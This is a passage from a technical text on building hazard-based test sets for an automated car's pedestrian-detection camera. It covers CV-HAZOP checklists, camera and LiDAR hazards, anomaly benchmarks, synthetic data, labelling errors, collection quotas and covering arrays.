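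Assigning the wrong distance to pixels is also very different from missing a pedestrian, and the six algorithms match pictures using hand-written rules rather than learned ones. Zendel and colleagues partly addressed this last gap in 2017 by including MC-CNN, a stereo method with a trained neural network. They found that images with listed hazards were over-represented among the difficult images for every algorithm and in every collection.

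### Hazards that affect a camera and a laser scanner together

Many developers add a second sensor so that one can make up for the other's errors. A common choice is LiDAR, which sends out pulses of laser light and measures how long each takes to return. If the camera and the LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 1 of 100 scenes, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in only 1 of 10,000. But if the same spray or black coat defeats both sensors, the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

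Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, looked for such common causes. They kept the CV-HAZOP model but made the scanner's own laser a separate location from the other light sources, and added parameters for how the scanner combines single measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Five experts produced 136 LiDAR entries and linked each to an existing entry for stereo cameras.

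The links show how one cause can affect both sensors in different ways. A very dark object loses its texture in the camera image and returns too little laser light for the LiDAR to detect it. Clear glass is invisible to the camera, and the LiDAR measures whatever is behind it. A few causes affect only one sensor. For example, retro-reflectors, which send light straight back to its source, can surround an object with false copies in the LiDAR data. Because the experts worked from the stereo list, the 136 entries don't show what share of all LiDAR hazards also affect cameras.

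To see how often camera and LiDAR data are both degraded in traffic, the researchers used A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi that contains both. They ran trained classifiers on about 41,000 camera images to find three hazards, and the classifiers flagged 3,455 images. People then checked each flagged image and judged how badly the LiDAR data from the same moment was degraded.

| Hazard in the camera image | Confirmed images | LiDAR unaffected | Slightly degraded | Strongly degraded |
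|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles, such as spray | 623 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 94 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Overexposure seldom affected both the camera and the LiDAR. Much of the overexposed area was bright sky, where a LiDAR scanner has nothing to measure. Particles degraded the LiDAR data in 68 percent of the images, and strongly in 29 percent. Many of these images show spray from cars on wet motorways, which made the scanner miss parts of the road and the vehicles. The underexposure figures come only from dark objects because A2D2 has no night scenes, so they aren't evidence against using LiDAR at night, when it has the advantage of providing its own light. The classifiers used for all these counts may have missed some images.

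The team also placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive scanner in a dark room. An empty acrylic stand returned 5 percent of the normal number of points, on average 1.85 metres too far back, because the laser mostly hit the wall behind it. With a sheet of paper in the stand, the number of points was normal. Retro-reflective material returned only a tenth of the usual points when the laser hit it head-on, which is worrying because road workers wear it to be seen. Black paint returned the full number of points with an error of about 2 centimetres, too small to matter for a pedestrian at that distance, but a black coat 50 metres away returns a much weaker signal. Infrared lamps aimed at the test object had no noticeable effect, while lamps aimed at the scanner left gaps in the data around the lamps.

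A laser scanner would probably help the invented camera more with a low sun than with spray. If the manufacturer adds one, the tests for spray and dark clothing have to use both sensors in the same scenes, because separate tests can't show how often the two sensors fail together.

### What depends on the experts

Nine people made the original list, and a different group might have listed different hazards. The list's size has also changed. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, gives about 1,500 potential weaknesses, and Zendel (2023) gives over 1,000 entries. Neither count measures how complete the list is, and what counts as an entry may have changed along with the content, since merging duplicates shortens a list without removing any hazards.

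A manufacturer can estimate how many hazards its list leaves out by having two teams compile lists independently. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the camera, the other lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all hazards, its list of 30 implies a total of 50. Together the teams have listed 46, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because experts who have had the same training and read the same papers tend to overlook the same hazards.

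HAZOP still depends on experts, but it makes their work easier to inspect. A reader can see that the team considered "medium, transparency, less" and how they interpreted it, and can add a meaning they missed. After an ordinary brainstorming session, nobody can tell whether the team rejected an idea or never had it.

### Causes inside a trained model

A more serious objection is that the list can miss failures caused by the training data. Zendel and colleagues define hazards as circumstances that cause a loss of information on the way from the scene to the output, and six of their seven locations come before the algorithm. This definition suits hazards such as fog and mud. But suppose a woman in a wheelchair crosses the street at noon, in clear air, in front of a clean lens. The image contains everything needed to detect her, but a network may still miss her because its training data rarely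 included wheelchairs. The checklist does touch on training. For instance, one entry covers a lamp in a new position, which can reduce the detection rate of an algorithm trained on old scenes, but the deviation there is in the lighting, not the training data.

Rare objects are a large part of this problem. According to Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, training data usually cover only a fraction of the kinds of object that a self-driving car will meet. Bias in the data also contributes. Zendel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Torralba and Efros successfully trained classifiers to recognize which dataset an image came from. If each dataset has such distinctive features, a network can learn those of its training data along with the task.

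A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. If most pedestrians in that data stand on crossings, the network may partly rely on the stripes to detect a person. The system then does well on crossings but misses a man who steps out between parked cars. A HAZOP of the light and the camera would not find this problem, because neither has gone wrong. HAZOP is also difficult to apply here because analysts look for deviations from the designers' intent, and the designers had no specific intent about how the network should use stripes.

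Later researchers have tried to extend the lists to such causes. Qi and colleagues keep HAZOP but apply it at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the model, and the inside of the model. In their example, an underwater robot has to find its dock by camera. At the system level, one hazard is an erratic course, and misclassified images are among its possible causes. The remedy depends on the classifier's training, which the system level doesn't include. At the second level, the analysts treat data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings and deployment as separate elements, and give the guide words new meanings. "Less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. The analysts also include attacks, such as someone slipping manipulated images into the training data.

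The method is easy to apply to the invented camera. For "labelling" and "part of", the annotators might have no instructions on whether to mark a person mostly hidden behind a car. If most annotators leave such people out, the network learns not to report them. The test would not reveal this error if its ground truth left out the same people.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start from five limitations of neural networks in driving: lack of generalization (doing well on data unlike the training data), efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They combine the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electronics of road vehicles, with an analysis of deliberate threats. They write that nobody had yet systematically studied the risks from these limitations in this field, more than ten years after CV-HAZOP. Some of the limitations can't be turned into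 a type of test image. A network too slow to keep up with the camera is too slow whatever the images show, and a lack of explainability mainly makes it harder for engineers to find out why a test failed.

Concerns of this kind, such as whether the network relies on a shortcut, are also harder to check than visual hazards like glare, because testers can't settle them by looking at a single image. They need to compare the network's results, for example on pedestrians on crossings and similar pedestrians elsewhere. They also have to examine the training data, which an outside tester may not have.

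### A short list for the invented camera

A complete list for the camera's operational design domain would have many dozens of entries. The table below gives a selection, with the numbers of the CV-HAZOP entries it draws on. The last two rows have no number because they concern the training data.

| Cause of failure | Entry | What a test scene has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Light source in view | 45 | A pedestrian next to a low sun or oncoming headlamps, with part of the image overexposed |
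| Light source switched off | 123 | A pedestrian at night under a broken street lamp |
| Strong and weak light together | 127 | A pedestrian in deep shadow beside a bright shop window |
| Fog or haze | 183 | A distant pedestrian in mist |
| Particles in the air | 245 | A pedestrian behind rain, snow or a vehicle's spray |
| Very dark object | 476 | Dark clothing against a dark background |
| Distorted reflections | 701 | A wet road that mirrors lamps and people |
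| Moving camera | 904 | A pedestrian with visible motion blur as the car turns |
| Dirt in front of the sensor | 916 | Dried mud on the windscreen between the camera and the pedestrian |
| Rare appearance | none | A wheelchair user, a child in costume, a person carrying a mattress |
| Possible shortcut | none | A pedestrian far from any crossing or pavement, and an empty crossing |

The last row includes the empty crossing because a shortcut can also cause false detections. The system may report a person where there are only stripes, making the car brake unnecessarily.

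The minimum hazard size suggested in the 2017 stereo method is too large for pedestrian detection. Under that method, a hazard should affect a reasonably large part of the image, such as 1/64, which is 4,800 pixels at 640 by 480. If the invented camera has that resolution and a 65-degree field of view, an adult 50 metres away is about 18 pixels tall and 5 wide, or roughly 90 pixels. A drop of water could cover the person completely and still be far below the minimum. The description of each hazard should therefore include its effect on the pedestrian as well as how much of the image it covers.

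The table also doesn't specify how dense the mist or how dark the coat should be. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't alter a person's decision, it shouldn't alter the system's either. The manufacturer could show volunteers the same street in increasingly thick artificial mist and note when they stop seeing the pedestrian. The camera has to detect the pedestrian up to that point too. This gives a testable limit without defining "pedestrian" in pixels, but it is a weak standard wherever people do badly themselves. Drivers also miss pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and a manufacturer that sells automatic braking for such nights can hardly use that to excuse its camera's failures.

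Most rows fit into the ten hazard groups that the testers already record for each scene, but for the shortcut row the testers need to add a field, such as whether the pedestrian is on a crossing. Otherwise, the man between the parked cars is recorded only as a person partly hidden by an object.

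## Building a test set from the list

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they have to find images that contain them. The best-documented attempt for street scenes is WildDash, a 2018 driving benchmark that Zendel and colleagues built from the CV-HAZOP checklist.

### From the checklist to 226 images

The team first defined the task, which is to give each pixel in a single colour image one of 28 labels, such as road, person or sky. The image is taken facing forwards from roughly where a driver or front passenger would sit. The labels come from Cityscapes, an older collection of street scenes mostly from Germany, so the team had to extend some definitions for the rest of the world. For example, an auto rickshaw counts as a motorcycle.

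Next, they shortened and reworded the checklist much as they had for stereo vision, again leaving out most hazards that involve time. They couldn't find enough real images to test each remaining hazard separately, and it is often impossible to tell from a picture which hazard caused an effect. Blur, for example, can come from movement or from poor focus. They therefore merged hazards with similar effects into the ten groups that the testers of the invented camera also use. But the "particles" group combines fog and heavy rain with slight snowfall, and results within it varied so much that the team planned to split it.

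The images came from YouTube dashcam videos whose owners had released them or given permission. A video qualified if the camera faced forwards and the footage included at least one hazard, with frames before and after it. The team chose individual frames with particular hazards in mind and mixed countries, seasons and road layouts. This left about 1,800 candidates, each of which they tagged with its surroundings, road layout and a severity for each hazard group.

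The researchers chose 211 positive test cases from the tagged frames, together covering all ten groups. They published 70 with ground truth and withheld the ground truth for the other 141. Adding 15 negative cases brought the hidden part to 156 images and the whole set to 226. Labelling only the chosen frames saved a lot of effort, because tagging a frame is quick, but labelling every pixel took an annotation service and many more hours of the researchers' own time.

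### What dashcams rarely show

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presented WildDash2, which has 5,032 frames from over 150 countries. Zendel and colleagues searched specifically for difficult scenes and neglected regions, and more than 2,000 frames come from places such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania.

Even so, some hazards rarely appear. Objects strongly hide other objects in 41 percent of the frames, but particles have a strong effect in only 1.9 percent, or about 96 frames. People and vehicles of very unusual appearance are in 0.5 percent, or about 25 frames, and strong lens distortion is in 0.1 percent, or about five. Rain is hard to photograph because in many still images the drops in the air are invisible, or the water is on the windscreen, which belongs to a different hazard group. The first WildDash included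 a few frames that the team had distorted artificially, but the team decided against this for WildDash2 to keep the images real.

The team also left faces unblurred, because a network trained on blurred faces might learn that a blurred patch means a person. They restricted access to registered researchers instead. This is a practical problem for pedestrian cameras, since privacy rules may push a manufacturer to blur the people it wants to detect.

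### Border cases, negative cases and their right answers

A border case has to lie close to a measurable limit. For example, if the manufacturer has tested volunteers in artificial mist, border scenes are those where the mist is just thin enough for the volunteers to see the pedestrian. It helps if most border scenes are extreme in only one respect, because otherwise nobody can tell which condition caused a failure.

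Negative cases need a different kind of ground truth. The 15 in WildDash include altered street scenes (such as one cut up and rearranged), images with no usable content (such as a black picture with an error message), and ordinary photographs of something other than a street (such as an anthill). In a picture of an aquarium, nothing corresponds to a street, so the only correct output is "invalid". In an upside-down street scene, a person can still tell the road from the sky, so WildDash accepts either the true label or "invalid". Labeling the upper part "sky" just because the sky is usually there is wrong, and a network the team tested did confuse road and sky in that area.

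WildDash2 has 144 negative cases, including drone views, paintings of street scenes and an indoor volleyball match. It provides best-effort ground truth for anything in these images that fits a label, and a system gets credit for either labelling those things correctly or marking the area as invalid. A system that marked every pixel invalid would therefore get a perfect score on the negative cases, but it would score very badly on the positive ones, so the negative score means little without the positive score.

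The invented camera reports boxes instead of labelled pixels, which makes the aquarium image a trickier case. "No pedestrian" would be true, but the braking software would treat it as a clear road. The testers should therefore require an explicit signal that the camera can't see the street. For an upside-down street with a woman in it, they can accept either a box around her or that signal, but not an empty result. Most of their negative cases should cover things that could happen to a car, such as a windscreen covered in snow, a camera knocked out of position or an image that has frozen.

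### Unknown objects in ordinary scenes

A picture of a real street is more likely to contain one strange object, such as a sheep or a mattress on the road, in an otherwise normal scene. Researchers call such objects anomalies, and several benchmarks measure whether a segmentation system detects them.

The easiest way to add objects to test images is to paste them in. For *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues cut cows, sofas and other objects out of photographs and placed them in Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and positions. A system could do well on these images by detecting traces of the pasting, so the benchmark also includes real photographs of objects on roads. If a system finds the pasted objects but misses the real ones, it has probably learned to detect the editing. To stop developers from tuning their systems to a known list of objects, the researchers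 planned to paste in new ones from the web every three months.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, criticize pasting objects into images because the lighting and orientation are often wrong. Their benchmark, CAOS, inserts 250 3D models into a driving simulator, which renders each with the right lighting. It also includes a set of real photographs in which motorcycles and trains serve as the unknown objects. To make them unknown, the researchers removed every image containing them from the training data. This works for research but not for testing a finished product, which will already have learned to recognize motorcycles.

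*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a set of images of real Indian traffic, where odd objects are common. The images include water tanks, heaps of sand, animals and deep potholes, some in rain or poor light. Annotators marked an object as an anomaly only if it was on the road or within about two metres of it.

| Benchmark | How the unknown object gets into the scene | Test images | Main weakness |
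|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted from another photograph | 1,000 | Traces of editing |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Placed on a real road | 275 | Mostly small objects in quiet places |
| CAOS StreetHazards | Rendered in a simulator | 1,500 | Doesn't look like a photograph |
| CAOS BDD-Anomaly | Real, but withheld from training | 361 | Only two kinds of object |
| ISSU | Already there | 980 photographs, 1,140 video frames | Two months' work for seven annotators |

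ISSU also shows that results can depend heavily on where the training images come from. The researchers set each method to find 95 percent of the anomalous pixels in the photographs, then counted its false alarms. One method, UNO, wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of the normal pixels after training on Indian roads and 92.9 percent after training on Cityscapes. Even with the Indian training, it wrongly flagged 89.7 percent of the normal pixels in video from a cheap dashcam. The videos also show different scenes, so the camera may not be the only cause, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that results from another camera apply to its own.

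For the invented camera, unknown objects mainly test for false positives. The camera shouldn't report a pedestrian when it sees a sheep or a coat on a hanger. Another function determines whether the car should brake for the sheep.

### Where the images can come from

Recorded drives give real images from the right camera, but rare hazards take a long time to turn up. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers specify minimum numbers of objects, along with weather, light and countries, and then look for the routes that fill the gaps in the fewest kilometres. Existing recordings can help with the search by showing a manufacturer what a hazard looks like, even if it then has to film the hazard again with its own camera. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts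 more than 600 papers since 2012 that present new real-world driving data, most of which other researchers rarely cite.

In a staged scene, testers place the hazard themselves. They know exactly where every object is, which helps them establish the ground truth, and they can repeat the scene with one thing changed. But staged scenes tend to be simple. The real photographs in Fishyscapes come from Lost and Found, a staged collection shot in the housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks of one city. Only nine of its objects are new to a system trained on its training images. Testers also can't send a person in front of a moving car at night, so they need a dummy, and a detector may respond differently to a dummy than to a person.

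Digital corruptions are filters applied to existing photographs. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, has 15 of them, including noise, blur and artificial fog, each at five severities. The filters leave every object in place, so the original ground truth still holds, and testers can compare the same scene with and without the hazard. They suit camera faults, such as sensor noise, better than weather. Real fog hides a distant pedestrian more than a near one, but a simple filter doesn't account for distance. Filters also don't add the umbrellas and hoods that people put up in the rain.

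A simulator can change one condition and leave the rest of the scene alone. In *UnrealStereo*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) built such a tool on a game engine to test stereo vision. They gradually made a television screen shinier and a glass door clearer, and measured how well five algorithms performed at each step. The tool also marks the shiny or transparent areas automatically, once someone has entered each object's material. Ready-made scenes cost less than 50 dollars, so most of the expense is in adding hazards the engine doesn't offer.

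Generative models can produce a picture from a written description, but the picture may not match the description. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that such models sometimes ignore details such as the colour of clothing and do poorly on things that are rare in their training data. Testers need pictures of rare things because the test set lacks them. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), researchers used an image generator to look for failures of an object detector, and 6.58 percent of the images caused one (apparently 5 out of 76). Some of the pictures contained unnatural text or objects, so a person has to check whether the hazard or a flaw in the picture caused the failure.

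### Whether synthetic failures predict real ones

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulator against two collections of real images. For each hazard, they calculated the correlation between the algorithms' errors in the simulator and their errors on real photographs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Indoors, the correlation was 0.76 for shiny surfaces and 0.87 for surfaces without texture. On the KITTI street scenes, it was 0.55 for shiny surfaces, 0.16 for surfaces without texture, and 0.75 for transparent surfaces.

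Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling this a strong correlation, because with only five algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual 5 percent test for chance, and none of these does. The size of the errors also differed between the simulator and KITTI. One algorithm got 60 percent of the pixels wrong on the simulator's shiniest surfaces, but 21 percent on shiny surfaces in KITTI. The researchers plausibly explain the 0.16 correlation by noting that the KITTI surfaces had more texture than the simulator's hardest setting, and that the correlation rose to 0.54 at the medium setting. If they are right, a simulator can be useful, but testers need real images to know which setting matches the street.

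Newer rendering methods rebuild a scene in three dimensions from a recorded drive. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a driving model's perception became only slightly worse when researchers replaced real camera images with such renderings. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), researchers regenerated the whole validation set of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and ran an existing detector on the result. Any manufacturer could run the same check. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) found that models agreed with people slightly less on synthetic street scenes than on real ones, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

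*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports results for image classifiers trained entirely on generated pictures. One classifier scored 97.9 percent on new pictures from the same generator but only 9.9 percent on real photographs. With an older generator, the figures were 79.6 and 45.5 percent. So if developers train a detector on generated images and testers use the same generator, the detector may score very well on the test and still fail on real photographs.

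It also isn't enough for the images to look real. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated the naturalness of simulated road scenes at 3.89 on average, compared with 3.98 for real ones. But networks react to differences that people don't notice, so we can't tell from human ratings whether a network will fail on the same scenes.

Failure rates on real and synthetic images can also be similar even when the failures occur in different scenes. Suppose the manufacturer stages 100 real scenes and rebuilds each in a simulator. The camera misses the pedestrian in 12 of the real scenes and 15 of the simulated ones, but it fails in both versions of only four scenes. About two would be expected by chance, so four is some improvement, but the simulator still failed to predict eight of the 12 real failures. Until a comparison like this shows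 good agreement scene by scene, the manufacturer should use synthetic images to look for weaknesses and real ones to estimate how often the camera fails.

### Ground truth where it is hardest to get

A hazard that hides a pedestrian from the vision system often hides them from the annotators too. Suppose 100 people are on a series of dark streets. The annotators, working from the images, see 90 of them, and the system detects 81 of those 90 and none of the other ten. The measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the true rate is 81 percent, because the test leaves out the ten people the annotators missed.

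KITTI's laser scanner likewise leaves gaps in the hardest areas. Zhang and colleagues give this as one possible reason why errors are lower on KITTI than in their simulator. ISSU labels pixels "void" if they fit neither a known class nor the definition of an anomaly, and the evaluation ignores them. This is reasonable for a distant blur that nobody can identify, but testers should count how many pedestrians they exclude this way.

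Testers can recover the missing people in several ways. An annotator can go through the video and find the man when he passes under a lamp two seconds later. A thermal camera beside the normal one can pick up people in the dark. In staged scenes, the testers already know where everyone stood. A photograph of the same street in clear weather shows where the walls and kerbs are, but the pedestrians will have moved.

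Annotators also make mistakes when they can see clearly. ISSU's annotators trained until their labels were 95 percent accurate. If the invented camera misses about 3 percent of pedestrians, errors in 5 percent of the labels would obscure that miss rate.

Some labelling errors are systematic. When the WildDash2 team checked the vehicles in Mapillary Vistas, a large collection of street images, they found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and 33 labelled as trucks. Under the dataset's own rules, all of them should have been labelled as trucks. Comparing annotators' labels with each other would hardly have exposed this error, because nearly all the annotators made the same choice, so someone had to compare the labels with the written rules.

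Developers often find label errors by looking at images where the model and the label disagree. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which developers send these images back to the annotators, then retrain the model on the corrected data. If testers use only this method on a test set, it biases the results: the score tends to rise with every correction, because they correct labels that wrongly count against the model but leave those that wrongly count in its favour. They should also recheck a random sample of the images where the model and the label agree.

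### Automatic hazard tags

A fleet of test cars records far more video than people can watch, so testers need software to find the frames with hazards. The WildDash2 team trained a classifier for each of the ten groups and tested them on about 1,060 frames. For six groups, including overexposure and underexposure, they estimate that the classifiers cut the work of finding interesting frames to about a tenth.

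Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful such a classifier is. The one for unusual people and vehicles had the highest accuracy, 94.4 percent, but it found only 8 of the 64 frames that contained any. A program that always answered "none" would have reached 94.0 percent. The classifier for particles was only 80 percent accurate, yet it was much more useful. The 247 frames it flagged included 66 of the 77 with particles, so a person could have found most of them by looking at a quarter of the images.

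Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, need no special training for each hazard. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 232 concepts, such as types of weather and hard-to-read signs, with ten images of each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the right concept in 73 percent of the images. GPT-4o recognised 40 percent when the prompt listed all the concepts together, but 73 percent when the researchers divided them among five "experts" and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Ünal and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for use on board a car, but good enough for sorting data offline if people check the results.

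Those images were mostly taken in daylight, and the researchers had chosen them to show each concept clearly. Yoo and colleagues tested three small open models on 800 harder frames from northern Europe. The table gives the share of frames for which the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, named the weather correctly.

| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
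| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model answered "snow" for 53 of the 200 clear frames, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. It may have taken "snow" to include snow on the ground, while the annotators meant falling snow. A more precise question might prevent these errors. Larger and newer models may also do better, including on light fog, but a manufacturer would have to check this on its own images.

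If the tagging software finds 9 percent of night scenes with light fog, testers who want 50 need an archive that contains about 550, and the ones they find will probably be the foggiest. The test set will then have few scenes with conditions that are hard for the software, and those conditions may well be hard for the camera too. Some developers also tag a whole clip from a single frame. The pipeline in *M4World* (2026), for example, takes the weather and time of day from the first frame. That may be fine for the weather, but testers who looked for glare this way would miss a car that drives out of a tunnel into a low sun.

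### A collection plan for the invented camera

The manufacturer wants 3,000 independent scenes, none from drives that supplied training images. It sets aside 150 for negative cases and 600 for ordinary scenes with no hazard. The other 2,250 each contain at least one hazard, and the manufacturer sets a minimum number for each group and severity.

Two of the ten groups, those for the lens and the visible part of the bonnet, need no quota because both are nearly the same in every picture from a car with one fixed camera. They varied in WildDash because its images came from many dashcams. The table covers the other eight. The fourth column shows how many high-severity scenes the manufacturer would get if its 3,000 scenes had the same mix as WildDash2.

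| Hazard group | Low | High | High, with WildDash2's mix | How to fill the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 200 | 150 | 180 | Drives with many turns, especially at night |
| Coverings on the road | 200 | 150 | 318 | Drives after rain, snow and leaf fall |
| Objects hiding others | 200 | 300 | 1,230 | Ordinary city drives |
| Overexposure | 200 | 200 | 246 | Drives towards a low sun |
| Underexposure | 200 | 300 | 201 | Night drives on poorly lit streets |
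| Particles | 200 | 200 | 57 | Drives planned around the weather forecast, staged spray |
| Unusual appearance | 200 | 200 | 15 | Volunteers with wheelchairs, costumes and large loads |
| Windscreen | 200 | 150 | 123 | Mud and water applied to the glass |

All the quotas are invented. If the camera misses 2 percent of pedestrians in a given condition, a group of 150 high-severity scenes that contain a pedestrian would show about three misses. The smallest quotas are therefore barely large enough to reveal a problem, and any scenes without pedestrians leave fewer that can reveal one. The largest gaps are in particles and unusual appearance, where even a manual search for scenes would fall short by 143 and 185, respectively. Ordinary driving won't close these gaps, so the manufacturer should budget for staged scenes from the start.

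The quotas add up to 3,250, more than the number of scenes available, because one scene can count towards several groups. But in at least half of each group's high-severity scenes, no other hazard should be severe, so that the testers can trace a failure to its cause. The 200 particle scenes need separate quotas for each type, perhaps 80 for rain and spray, 60 for mist and 60 for snow, because otherwise the team might fill the whole group with rain.

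About 60 percent of the scenes in each group should contain a pedestrian, and the rest should have none, to test for false positives. For underexposure, that gives 300 dark scenes with a pedestrian. At least half of all the pedestrians should be away from a crossing, and some of the crossings should be empty, in case the network relies on the stripes to detect pedestrians.

The team films first, then uses software to suggest tags and has people confirm them. Those people also check a random sample of untagged frames to find out what the software misses. Annotators draw the boxes only after these checks. Once a group meets its quota, the team stops adding scenes to it. Simulated and generated images go into a separate collection and don't count towards any quota. When the camera misses a pedestrian in one of these images, the team tries to stage the same scene with the real camera. If the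 failure recurs, the real image goes into the next version of the test set.

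## Finding what the test set leaves out

A test set can meet every quota in its collection plan and still lack the kind of scene that later causes an accident. If the missing hazard was listed in advance, the gap is easy to find by checking the images for it. Gaps that involve combinations of hazards, or causes that nobody listed, are harder to find.

### Checking a dataset against the list

Hazard coverage is the share of the relevant listed hazards that occur in a test set. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues measured it for the three stereo collections they used to try out their checklist. They counted each of the 289 relevant hazards as covered if a collection had at least one example of it.

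| Collection | Image pairs | Hazards found | Hazard coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so adding images doesn't necessarily close many gaps. Even if the three collections had no hazards in common, they would contain only 167 of the 289, so at least 122 (42 percent) appear in none of them. Most of the hazards the experts found involve overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or objects that hide each other. Many effects of the air, the camera's sensor, and multiple light sources acting together are missing from all three collections.

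In 2017, Zendel and colleagues repeated the audit with their shorter list of 117 hazards on five datasets: Middlebury, KITTI, HCI Training (difficult road scenes), and the computer-generated Sintel and Freiburg. At least two people examined each dataset. No dataset had more than 16 of the hazards, and together the five had 48, or 41 percent. Another 50 didn't occur in any of the datasets. The remaining 19 apparently appeared only in images where the ground truth was missing, the affected area was too small, or the experts disagreed.

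The researchers published 32 of the missing cases as suggestions for new datasets, half of them border cases and half negative. The border cases include a long neon tube in view and the coloured rings of an oil slick. The negative cases include a cracked lens and a concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down.

Two of the nine numbered entries on the invented camera's short list are also among the 32: particles in the air (245) and dried mud in front of the sensor (916). Zendel and colleagues treat both as negative cases for stereo vision. But a city car drives through spray and mud every winter, so the manufacturer has to treat the milder forms as border cases.

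### Why one example per hazard is weak coverage

The manufacturer would learn little by adding only one image for each missing entry, even though this would raise its hazard coverage to 100 percent. Suppose the camera misses one in five pedestrians who stand in front of a low sun. If the test set has only one such scene, the camera has an 80 percent chance of passing it, and if it passes, the testers will believe that it can reliably detect pedestrians against a low sun. That scene may also be an easy one, with the sun at the left edge of the picture and the pedestrian on the right.

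The 2015 paper recommends leaving out test data that contain only hazards already found, to avoid redundancy. That works for checking which hazards are present, but it leaves too few examples to measure how well the system performs on them. By 2017, the researchers had written that "more than a single data point is needed for representative statistics". They recommended series of images in which a hazard gradually worsens until the algorithm fails.

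For the invented camera, such a series could show a woman on the pavement with the sun 30, 20, 10 and 5 degrees away from her in the picture. If the camera detects her at 10 degrees but not at 5, the testers know they need more scenes around those angles.

### Hazards in combination

Light mist or a slightly dirty windscreen alone may leave enough contrast for the camera to detect a pedestrian, but the two together may not. The manufacturer can't film all 59,049 combinations of its ten hazard groups, each with three levels of severity, but it can aim to include every combination of two hazards. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 combinations of severity, which makes 405. There are 120 × 27, or 3,240, combinations of three hazards.

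Each scene has a severity for all ten groups, so it covers 45 of the 405 pairs, and the testers can cover them all with fewer than 405 scenes. A covering array is a table of tests chosen so that every pair occurs in at least one test. The array below covers four groups with nine scenes.

| Scene | Underexposure | Particles | Windscreen | Objects hiding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
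| 2 | none | low | low | low |
| 3 | none | high | high | high |
| 4 | low | none | low | high |
| 5 | low | low | high | none |
| 6 | low | high | none | low |
| 7 | high | none | high | low |
| 8 | high | low | none | high |
| 9 | high | high | low | none |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of severity, each exactly once, so these nine scenes cover all 54 pairs using only nine of the 81 possible full combinations. But they cover only 36 of the 108 triples. For example, scene 9 combines a dark street with heavy rain, but its windscreen is only slightly dirty, and no scene in the table has all three at high severity. For all ten groups, about 15 scenes are enough to cover every pair, and fewer than 100 can cover every triple.

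Covering arrays come from ordinary software testing, where there is good evidence for them. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) studied failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70 to 97 percent of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six.

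This evidence may not apply to a vision network, because the result of one test is a poor predictor of the others in its class. The hypothetical camera might detect the pedestrian in nine scenes tagged "high underexposure, high particles" and miss her in the tenth, so the testers need many scenes for each pair of conditions.

The collection plan provides few scenes with two severe hazards. Its eight hazard groups form 28 pairs. Half of the high-severity scenes are reserved for a single severe hazard, which leaves about 410 scenes for the pairs, or about 15 each. Nine of those 15 contain a pedestrian. If the camera missed one in five pedestrians in such scenes, it would still have a 13 percent chance of detecting all nine. The manufacturer should therefore choose the few pairs that matter most, such as darkness with rain, and collect many more scenes for those.

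### Coverage of the operational design domain

An operational design domain also includes conditions that aren't hazards, such as speed, time of day and traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers of machine-learning systems to show that their data include all the relevant combinations of conditions in this domain (completeness) and contain them in the intended proportions (representativeness).

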